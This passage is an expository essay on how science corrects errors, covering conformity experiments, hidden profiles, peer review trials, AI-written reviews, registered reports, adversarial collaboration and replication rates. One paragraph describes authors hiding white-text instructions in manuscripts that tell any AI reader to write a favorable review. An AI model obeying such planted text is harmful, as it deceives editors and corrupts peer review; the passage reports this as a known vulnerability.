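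Confidence had more influence on a problem that the researchers gave to French 10-year-olds. They adapted it from an old puzzle about a man who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He makes $20, but many people insist that he makes $10. When a child had the right answer but was not the most confident in the group, the group got this problem right in only four of seven cases, compared with 11 of 12 for two other problems. These numbers are small, but earlier experiments with adults had similar results. Trouche and colleagues describe one in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer.

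Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer often did not mention it if they were unsure of themselves. These groups failed because the other members had no chance to judge the argument.

### One person against a majority

People may keep quiet even about something they can plainly see. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated a student in a room with six to eight others who were secretly working for him. Everyone had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People doing this alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students Asch tested this way went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers on those trials, though about a quarter of them never did.

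Students gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but 15 opponents had no more effect than three. With one ally who answered correctly, students made only a quarter as many errors. Even an ally whose answers were further off than the majority's reduced errors to 9%. When a truthful ally joined the majority halfway through, errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally.

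Asch's experiments are relevant to freedom from coercion, although nobody threatened the students and they had little to lose. They also suggest that critics can make it easier for one another to speak. If ten people in a community see an error and all are afraid to mention it, the first to speak may encourage the others to do the same.

Yielding could be reasonable. If six people with good eyesight all disagree with you about a line, you have some reason to doubt your own eyes. When Asch interviewed the students afterwards, some who had yielded said they had concluded that they were wrong, while others had gone along so as not to spoil his results. In both cases, the group didn't learn what they had seen. Other students believed the majority was right but kept reporting what they saw, because they thought that was their job. Such reports are more useful to a group because listeners can count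 them as separate observations.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's conformity experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. They also tested political opinions. When everyone else said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when everyone else said they should not. The average difference over five such questions was 38 percentage points. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also records a 2019 Bosnian experiment with an error rate of 35.4%. However, an earlier analysis of 44 strict replications found an average of 25%, so the size of the effect is less certain than these similar results suggest.

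### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also reach a wrong answer when nobody feels any pressure and every member is sincere. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) described how this happens. Suppose three people must choose between candidates A and B, and all the facts about them are equally important. Seven facts favor A (a1 to a7) and four favor B (b1 to b4), but no member knows all eleven.

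| Member | Facts favoring A | Facts favoring B |
|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| All three together | 7 facts | 4 facts |

Each member of a group knows three facts in favor of option A and four in favor of option B, so each prefers B at first. If they told each other everything they knew, they would see that A is better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

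Stasser and Titus expected discussion to fail for two reasons. First, a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it. A fact known to all three members then comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. On average, the group would hear roughly three facts in favor of each candidate, although the full list favors A by seven to four. Second, people tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer. If this halves the chance that they mention a fact in favor of A, the group would hear only 1.7 such facts on average, against 3.1 for B.

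Stasser and Titus asked 228 students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and his rivals had four each. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose him, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When each member read about only two of his good points, fewer than a quarter of groups chose him, although the members together still had all the information.

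In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all knew everything. Groups chose better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member knew. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended on how much unshared information they discussed and was unaffected by the amount of shared information.

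These results support Merton's norm that findings should belong to the whole community. They also show how agreement can mislead. X, Y and Z all prefer B before they meet because of the same four facts, and an outsider could mistake their agreement for three independent judgments. Publishing all the evidence would help but might not be enough, because people also judge new facts in the light of their first preference. By one estimate, almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if their members shared every fact.

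### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A group whose members all start with the same preference might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it, regardless of the advocate's own view. Mill doubted that people could learn much from objections that nobody sincerely held. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested a similar idea in 2001 by comparing appointed advocates with people who really held a minority view. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

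In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported a study of 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three in which either everyone favored the same option or one person disagreed. They told some groups of each kind to use a devil's advocate. When the groups asked for further information, they tended to choose information that supported the option they favored, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

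In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and another team gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job applicants. Groups whose members all preferred the same inferior applicant hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed found the best applicant more often, even when every member had started with a wrong choice. They did better still when one member had favored the best applicant from the start. Asch had also found that dissenters could be useful even when they were more wrong than the majority.

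A devil's advocate may still be better than none. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used one made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, tested a procedure in which members act as advocates for the options. It led groups to bring up more facts, both shared and unshared.

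*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) presents a model that suggests why appointed critics might have mixed effects. In this model, a group's success depends on how intensively its members discuss and think about the evidence and on how biased they are in doing so. A devil's advocate can easily prolong a discussion, but she may do less to reduce bias if the others know that she doesn't mean what she says and feel free to dismiss it.

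### Who should talk to whom

Experiments on communication networks have had mixed results on whether groups do better when everyone can see everyone else's work, much as the Zollman effect depends on the problem. For *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the best spot. Groups did better in efficient networks, where information could reach everyone in few steps.

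In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) found the opposite. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics for eight pairs of competitions. In one, participants predicted a company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include, which allowed 16,384 possible models. One group in each pair had a complete network, with a leaderboard of its four best models. The other group formed a ring, and each member could see the models of four neighbors. In each of 15 rounds, participants could change their own model or copy someone else's.

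After the first round, the average model in groups with complete networks was 69% better than in the rings, because 64% of participants had immediately copied the best one available. But by the end of each of the eight trials, the rings had found better models. In four trials they found the best possible model, which no group with a complete network did. Participants in the two kinds of network were equally willing to try something new, but the rings found 36% more distinct models because their members were starting from different places.

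The difference between the two studies probably comes from the type of problem. On Mason and Watts's map, players could try any location, and a good spot usually had other good spots nearby. A crowd that gathered around one success could therefore keep improving on it. In Brackbill and Centola's task, the value of one variable depended on the others. Suppose that adding either rainfall or public holidays to the sales model makes it worse, but adding both makes it better. Participants could change only one variable at a time, and the software undid any change that made the model worse. Someone who started with neither variable could never reach the better model on her own, and if everybody had copied her, the whole group would have been stuck.

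The same restrictions make the ring's advantage less relevant to most research, since scientists can change many things at once and tolerate poor results for a while. They can also explain their ideas to each other, which Brackbill and Centola did not allow participants to do. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) presents a model in which sparse networks do better when people mostly copy each other, and dense networks do better when people mostly combine their different perspectives.

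A group may also have to give up an answer it has already accepted. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, gave 1,620 people a murder mystery in which early clues pointed to an innocent suspect and the decisive clues came later. Groups recovered better from the early mistake when communication ran through a few central members. People at the edges had less contact with one another, so they were freer to change their minds, and the central members could pass on their ideas. Groups had no such advantage when the central members influenced everyone else but did not hear from them.

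### When the right answer is hard to recognize

In the card puzzle, one person who understands the answer can usually show the others why it is right, but many scientific claims can't be demonstrated so easily. Trouche and colleagues point to a 1993 study in which children discussed a physics problem that required them to distinguish an object's speed from the rate at which it turns. The children lacked these concepts, and discussion made their answers worse. Adults who read arguments about certain probability problems, which experts had disagreed about for years, were no more likely to be convinced by the standard answer than by its rival. The rule that truth wins therefore seems to hold only among people who can check the argument, which a judge reading a debate between experts may be unable to do.

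Rewards for being right may not stop people from conforming to others' wrong answers. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment with 90 people in which two actors gave wrong answers about what an eyewitness would have seen. Offering money for accuracy made participants conform less on easy questions but more on hard ones. This makes sense if people rely on others when they cannot trust their own judgment, but the sample was small.

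Colleagues may also behave differently from the strangers who took part in most of these experiments. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the guilty suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had different clues, because they were more inclined to pool them. Colleagues may therefore share evidence better than the students in a typical hidden-profile study. But a young researcher who contradicts a senior colleague may risk a job, whereas a student in Asch's laboratory risked only brief embarrassment. Unlike the groups in these experiments, scientists also have years to find a mistake and can collect new data.

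The results on hidden profiles and dissent are more likely to carry over to hard questions than the results on the card puzzle. No single argument in a hidden profile proves which candidate is best, so members have to collect and weigh many facts, as scientists often do. An ally or a dissenter can also help without being right. These findings suggest that human groups, like panels of AI reviewers, should record their judgments and evidence before they talk, so that what a member saw is on record even if she later gives way to the majority.

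## Trials of peer review, registered reports and adversarial collaboration

Journals and conferences have also run experiments on their expert reviewers. In some trials, editors planted errors in a manuscript and counted how many the reviewers found. In others, two committees separately judged the same papers.

### How many errors reviewers find

*Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) reports a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which researchers added eight weaknesses to an accepted paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses they found.

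In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers made little difference.

These figures might exaggerate the problem, since a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

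Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which helps if the reviewers miss different things. Suppose each reviewer has a 25% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others. Three reviewers would then find 58% of the errors. Now suppose instead that each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding any error in one half of the errors, and no chance of finding the rest. Each reviewer still finds 25% on average, but three reviewers would find only 44%, and even a hundred could not find more than half. The reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' study did tend to miss some of the same kinds of errors, especially those that concerned the context of a study.

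A reviewer with different expertise may therefore help more than another of the same kind. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the randomized trials in medical journals. Training reviewers did not improve their reports, and checklists did not improve the final papers. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the papers by 0.58 standard deviations, which would put a typical paper ahead of about 72% of those reviewed without one. However, both trials of statistical reviewers took place at the same Spanish journal, and the researchers scored how clearly and completely each paper described its study, not whether its conclusions were true.

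### Naming the reviewers

Some journals reveal reviewers' names to authors. This makes reviewers answerable for what they write, but it may also frighten them. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) points out that young researchers and others with little power have the most to fear from retaliation by authors.

Across the trials that Bruce and colleagues combined, named reviewers wrote slightly better reports than anonymous reviewers (by 0.14 standard deviations) and were less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.56). If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of all papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 36%.

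The lower rejection rate among named reviewers could mean that they are too timid or that anonymous reviewers are too harsh. The trials cannot settle this because nobody knew which papers deserved rejection. In Godlee's trial, reviewers who signed their reports found as many weaknesses as those who did not, so any timidity probably affects what reviewers recommend more than what they notice.

The trials may also have missed the reviewers with the most to lose from signing. According to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, 76% of reviewers in a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* agreed to sign. Their reports scored 5.5% higher than unsigned ones, but this doesn't show how the other 24% would have behaved if the journal had forced them to sign.

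### When two committees judge the same papers

In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two independent committees judge about 10% of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyzes the results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment at the 2021 conference, in which the committees did not know that another committee was judging the same papers.

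| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees rejected most submissions, so they could agree about most papers and still disagree about half of those each one accepted. In 2021 both committees accepted 99 papers and they split on 203. The remaining 580 were rejected by both or withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. The committees did much better than chance. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected.

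NeurIPS is probably not unusual in this respect. Aczel and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was only 0.34. If two panels of three such reviewers averaged their scores, the correlation between the two averages would be about 0.61, close to the 0.59 between the committees' final scores at NeurIPS in 2021.

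Not all of this disagreement involved mistakes. The organizers of the 2021 experiment asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened. They judged the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, their own committee right in 45% and the other committee right in 7%. In some cases, one committee had missed a faulty proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had found. But two competent committees can also reasonably disagree about whether a sound paper is interesting. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

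Agreement would not have proved the committees right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would make consistent but worthless decisions. They also suggest that inconsistent mistakes may do less harm than consistent ones, because they don't shut any type of paper out everywhere. For example, a good paper with a 50% chance at each of three conferences has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. But resubmitting also helps bad papers. One with a 15% chance at each conference has a 39% chance of getting into at least one.

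Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers later cited the papers. Among the 414 papers that the 2014 conference accepted, they found no significant correlation. Among the 680 rejected papers that they traced, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognizing weak papers but poor at recognizing the best ones. Citations measure attention rather than truth, so the comparison does not show how well reviewers recognized errors. The 2021 results are consistent with the conclusion about the best papers, however, since the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only three in common.

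### Machine reviewers

Human reviewers are in short supply, and AI systems can now write reviews cheaply. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest use of AI-written reviews so far, at the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence. In less than a day, and for under $1 per paper, the system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review. It examined each paper in five stages, for argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and importance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticized and revised its own draft. The organizers labeled the AI reviews clearly, left out any score or recommendation, and kept all the human reviewers.

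In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. Of the reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from the AI.

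Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. Their system found 64% of them, compared with 43% when an AI model was simply asked once to review the paper. It would be unfair to the human reviewers at the *British Medical Journal* to compare these results with theirs, which were between a quarter and a third of planted errors. An AI model wrote the errors for the AAAI-26 test, which may have made them easier for AI systems to find. Another model judged whether the review had caught them, and no human reviewed the altered papers.

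*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on papers before authors submit them to journals. The sample contained 134 expert reviews of 124 manuscripts, which authors and former editors had rated highly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the unlabeled AI and human reviews in pairs. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and the other two had no consistent winner.

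AI models may simply favor AI writing. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). They also had three former journal editors judge ten pairs each, and the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they may have rewarded comments that merely sounded right. This is less worrying because a separate check against the manuscripts found that 5% of the AI's claims were wrong, compared with 16% of the human reviewers'.

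This is strong evidence that AI can give authors more useful comments than good human experts, at least on the kinds of papers that rapidPeer handles. It is weaker evidence about error correction, because King and Worthington did not plant errors and could not count how many real ones the AI or the human experts missed. They also did not test whether authors' revisions improved the papers. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) calls their method flawed. Turner accepts that AI can help authors but thinks an accountable person should still decide what a journal publishes.

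Other comparisons have given mixed results. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes two from the same year. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria.

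AI reviewers can also be too generous. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than 25% of submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. These recommendations would have been little use to an editor, though Verma gave the models no target acceptance rate, and newer models may be stricter.

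Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that authors can easily exploit machine reviewers. One trick is to hide instructions in a manuscript, for example in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to write a favorable review. A human reviewer would ignore such instructions, but an AI may follow them. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found them in 17 papers posted online.

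If many journals used the same model, an author could use a trick that worked on it at all of them. Turner describes a partial remedy that King and Worthington suggest. A journal would publish one set of reviewing instructions, which authors could use to improve their papers, and keep a second set secret for its own check. This would make it harder to tailor a paper to the reviewer, but both reviews could still share the model's blind spots.

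Conferences may find it hard to control how human reviewers use AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned reviewers at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, to rules that either banned AI or allowed limited help from it. The rules had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But in a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI, and the other group did not have to use it. The trial therefore measured the effect of the rules, which may be much smaller than the effect of using AI.

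### Registered reports

Even a perfect reviewer cannot correct a literature in which negative results never appear. Under the usual system, editors and reviewers see the results before they decide, so they may prefer papers that confirm a hypothesis. Authors who know this may leave out failed studies or try several analyses until one works. A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts on its question and method before anyone knows the results. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, at the suggestion of the psychologist Chris Chambers. It works as follows:

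1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they collect data.
2. Reviewers criticize the plan while it is still possible to change it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results.
4. The authors carry out the study and write it up, labeling any analyses they did not plan.
5. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data. They may not reject the paper because the results are disappointing.

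Registered reports commit everyone to a public standard before anyone knows whom it will favor. They also prevent the publication bias that Nissen and colleagues modeled.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

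The figure for ordinary papers is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists find. Suppose studies detect 80% of real effects and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the results would be positive. We would expect a rate of 44% if about half of the hypotheses were true.

Scheel and colleagues did not run a randomized test, though, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Researchers chose the format themselves, perhaps because they expected a negative result or wanted protection against one. More than half of the registered reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted, whereas almost none of the ordinary papers were. Among the registered reports that tested something new, the rate of positive results was 50%. This suggests that replications explain only a small part of the difference,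 but researchers may have saved their safest hypotheses for ordinary papers. A funder could test this by approving a set of study plans and then randomly choosing which ones to publish as registered reports.

The lower rate of positive results in registered reports would not be an improvement if the studies were worse. In 2021 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to assess registered reports and similar ordinary papers. The registered reports scored at least as well on all 19 criteria, including the rigor of their methods. This comparison was not randomized either, and reviewers could often recognize the format.

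### A retracted paper about rigor

In 2023 John Protzko, Brian Nosek, Leif Nelson, Jonathan Schooler and others, some of them among the best-known advocates of such reforms, published what looked like direct evidence for them in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and tried to replicate each other's findings. The laboratories used large samples, shared their methods in detail and preregistered their studies, publicly recording their plans in advance. About 86% of the replications succeeded, and when one laboratory repeated another's study, the effect was on average 97% as large as the original. The researchers concluded that these practices make high replicability achievable.

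Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer raised two main objections. First, the project had no comparison group. The laboratories had run pilot studies and chosen which effects to pursue, and strong effects tested on large samples usually replicate with or without preregistration. The project could therefore show that high replication rates are possible, but not that the recommended practices caused them.

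Their other objection was more embarrassing. The authors had said that they preregistered all the analyses, but they had not preregistered the one that supported the paper's main claim. The project's public files showed that Schooler had originally wanted it to investigate the "decline effect", a tendency for findings to shrink as researchers repeat them. The published paper instead presented replicability as the main question and gave much less attention to the largely negative evidence on decline.

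The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, about ten months after publishing it. The editors cited the false statements about preregistration, a lack of transparency about the project's original purpose, and measures and analyses chosen by people who already knew the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration but rejected the other criticisms. The editors invited them to submit a new version.

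In this case the community completed all the steps of self-correction. The critics could check the claim because the authors had followed their own advice and made their files public. They could also appeal to a standard the authors had spent years promoting. But the journal's reviewers could have checked the same files before publication. Instead, two critics had to do it later, in their own time, while criticizing some of the most influential people in their field. The retraction also leaves open whether rigorous practices improve replication rates, which would take a study with a comparison group to answer.

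### Designing a study with an opponent

Bak-Coleman and Devezer criticized a finished study. Opponents can also criticize a study's design, before either side has a result to defend. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term.

One adversarial collaboration settled much of a dispute between Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once income passed about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Killingsworth found that it continued to rise. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. They reported in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income for most people, but leveled off among the unhappiest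 15 to 20%. Kahneman's earlier questions did not distinguish well between degrees of happiness among people who were already happy, so his data mainly reflected the pattern in the unhappy group.

Ceci, Clark, Jussim and Williams made a general case for adversarial collaboration in a 2025 article, "Teams of rivals", which Mayo discusses in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*. They argue that each side will be strongly motivated to test the other's predictions, so the conclusion deserves more confidence than one either side reached alone. They also hope such projects will inform political disputes and help restore trust in science.

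Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, was pleased that they drew on her idea of severe testing. In her account, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. Severity depends on what the test can detect, not on why people ran it, so an opponent's hostility is useful only if it leads to a severe test. Opponents may instead compromise on an experiment that is comfortable for both.

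### A test of two theories of consciousness

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* one of the largest adversarial collaborations, on two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, an experience depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central.

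Supporters of the two theories agreed on the experiments and predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. The team showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It recorded their brain activity with three methods, including electrodes already implanted in the brains of patients with epilepsy.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
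|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person is seeing? | The back of the brain is enough | The prefrontal cortex also holds this information | Both areas held information about the type of picture, but the prefrontal cortex held little about details such as which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted as long as the picture. The front responded when it appeared but generally not when it disappeared |
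| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The front and back, briefly | No sustained synchrony at the back, and some brief synchrony between front and back |

Each theory had some successes and at least one important failure. Integrated information theory had the most trouble with synchrony, because its supporters think that connections within the back of the brain determine what a person experiences. The most serious problem for global workspace theory was the missing burst of activity when a picture disappeared. If people consciously notice that change, the workspace should have broadcast it.

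Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasized the lasting activity at the back of the brain, and suggested that the electrodes had covered too little of the brain to detect the synchrony their theory predicted. Supporters of the workspace theory emphasized the information in the prefrontal cortex. They suggested that participants might not have been attending to the moment when a picture vanished, and argued that activity at the back of the brain could reflect ordinary visual processing, conscious or not.

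These replies may be correct. Astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, and a single failed prediction may reflect a bad measurement. But people who offer such explanations only after a failure make their theory harder to test. By Mayo's criterion, some of the successes were also weak evidence. Many scientists who reject integrated information theory would also expect visual areas to stay active while a picture is visible, so the theory could have passed that test even if it were false.

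Researchers who supported neither theory also criticized the project. After the consortium presented its first results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage treating it as a leading theory that had survived a rigorous test, and argued that the experiments had not tested its central claims. An adversarial collaboration can test two theories fairly against each other and still omit the criticism that other researchers consider most important.

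Nevertheless, the consortium had supporters of both theories commit publicly to predictions, and everyone could see which ones failed. Separate laboratories rarely achieve this. Future opponents could get a clearer verdict by also agreeing in advance on how good the measurements must be for a negative result to count.

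## How well the published record corrects itself

Few claims face the organized scrutiny that the two theories of consciousness did. A few reviewers read a typical paper before a journal publishes it, and after that, later researchers find its errors only if they happen to look for them. Researchers who study science have followed published claims through the steps of self-correction to see where errors go uncorrected.

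### How often anyone checks

Deliberate replication is rare. *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution* reports that a search of 38,730 papers found only nine true replications. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites surveys in which replications made up about 1% of the papers in 100 leading journals and 54% of social science reviewers preferred to publish studies with new findings.

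These counts miss some informal checking. A scientist who builds on a false result may notice the error when her own experiment fails, though she may never publish the failure. A looser definition of replication gives a much higher rate. In one count of a psychology journal's first three issues of 1993, 33 of 42 papers qualified as replications because the count included "conceptual" ones, which test the same idea by a different method. But when a conceptual replication fails, people can easily blame the new method and keep the old claim.

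Rerunning the original analysis takes fewer resources than repeating the study, but it requires the data. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the largest investigation so far, SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers examined social and behavioral science papers from 2009 to 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers.

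Some journals have since begun requiring authors to share data and code. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) looked at 12 such journals in economics and political science. The share of papers in these journals that came with data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% by 2021.

### How often findings fail

Psychologists made the problem of failed replications famous in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Nearly all the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications found one. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) report that six such projects successfully replicated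 47% of 190 claims. They also describe a review that supported none of 18 hypotheses about how particular genes contribute to depression, although more than 1,000 articles had investigated those genes' effects.

The newest projects are larger or cover other fields:

| Project | What researchers checked | Meaning of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 100 psychology studies, with new data | Significant effect in the original direction | 36% |
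| SCORE, 2026 | 164 social and behavioral science papers, with new data | Significant effect in the original direction | 49% |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2025 | 47 biomedical experiments, with new data | Five different definitions | 15% to 45% |
| SCORE, 2026 | 143 papers, with the same data and analysis | At least approximately the same result | 74% |
| Institute for Replication, 2026 | 110 economics and political science papers, with the authors' data and code | The published result reappears | 85% |

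*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications, which followed plans that reviewers had approved in advance. The median effect fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For about one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The sample is not fully random, because teams began work on only 198 of 1,500 eligible papers, mostly those that were feasible to repeat.

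*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* describes a replication project that covered three common laboratory methods: a test of whether cells are alive, a measure of gene activity and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. The organizers assigned each experiment to three laboratories and withheld the original results from them while they planned the work. After posting their first findings, the organizers discovered copying and calculation errors that their own checks had missed. They found these errors because they went back over each experiment with the laboratories, and they revised the data for 26 replications, 18% of the total.

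A result can also hold up when rerun and still depend on one way of analyzing the data. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers in whatever way they thought reasonable. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. When teams at the Institute for Replication varied the analysis, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant. Brodeur and colleagues found that teams with more coding experience reported lower rates, which suggests that less experienced checkers miss problems.

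None of these rates describes science as a whole, because they depend heavily on which claims researchers choose to replicate. *Psychology, replication & beyond* contrasts the Many Labs project, which had a high success rate, with 13 replications of much-discussed findings whose truth was uncertain, 10 of which failed. Large clinical trials seem to do better. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, Da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) identified 89 medical studies with more than 2,000 citations each. They found replications for only 24, of which 20 held up.

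### Why the rate depends on the definition

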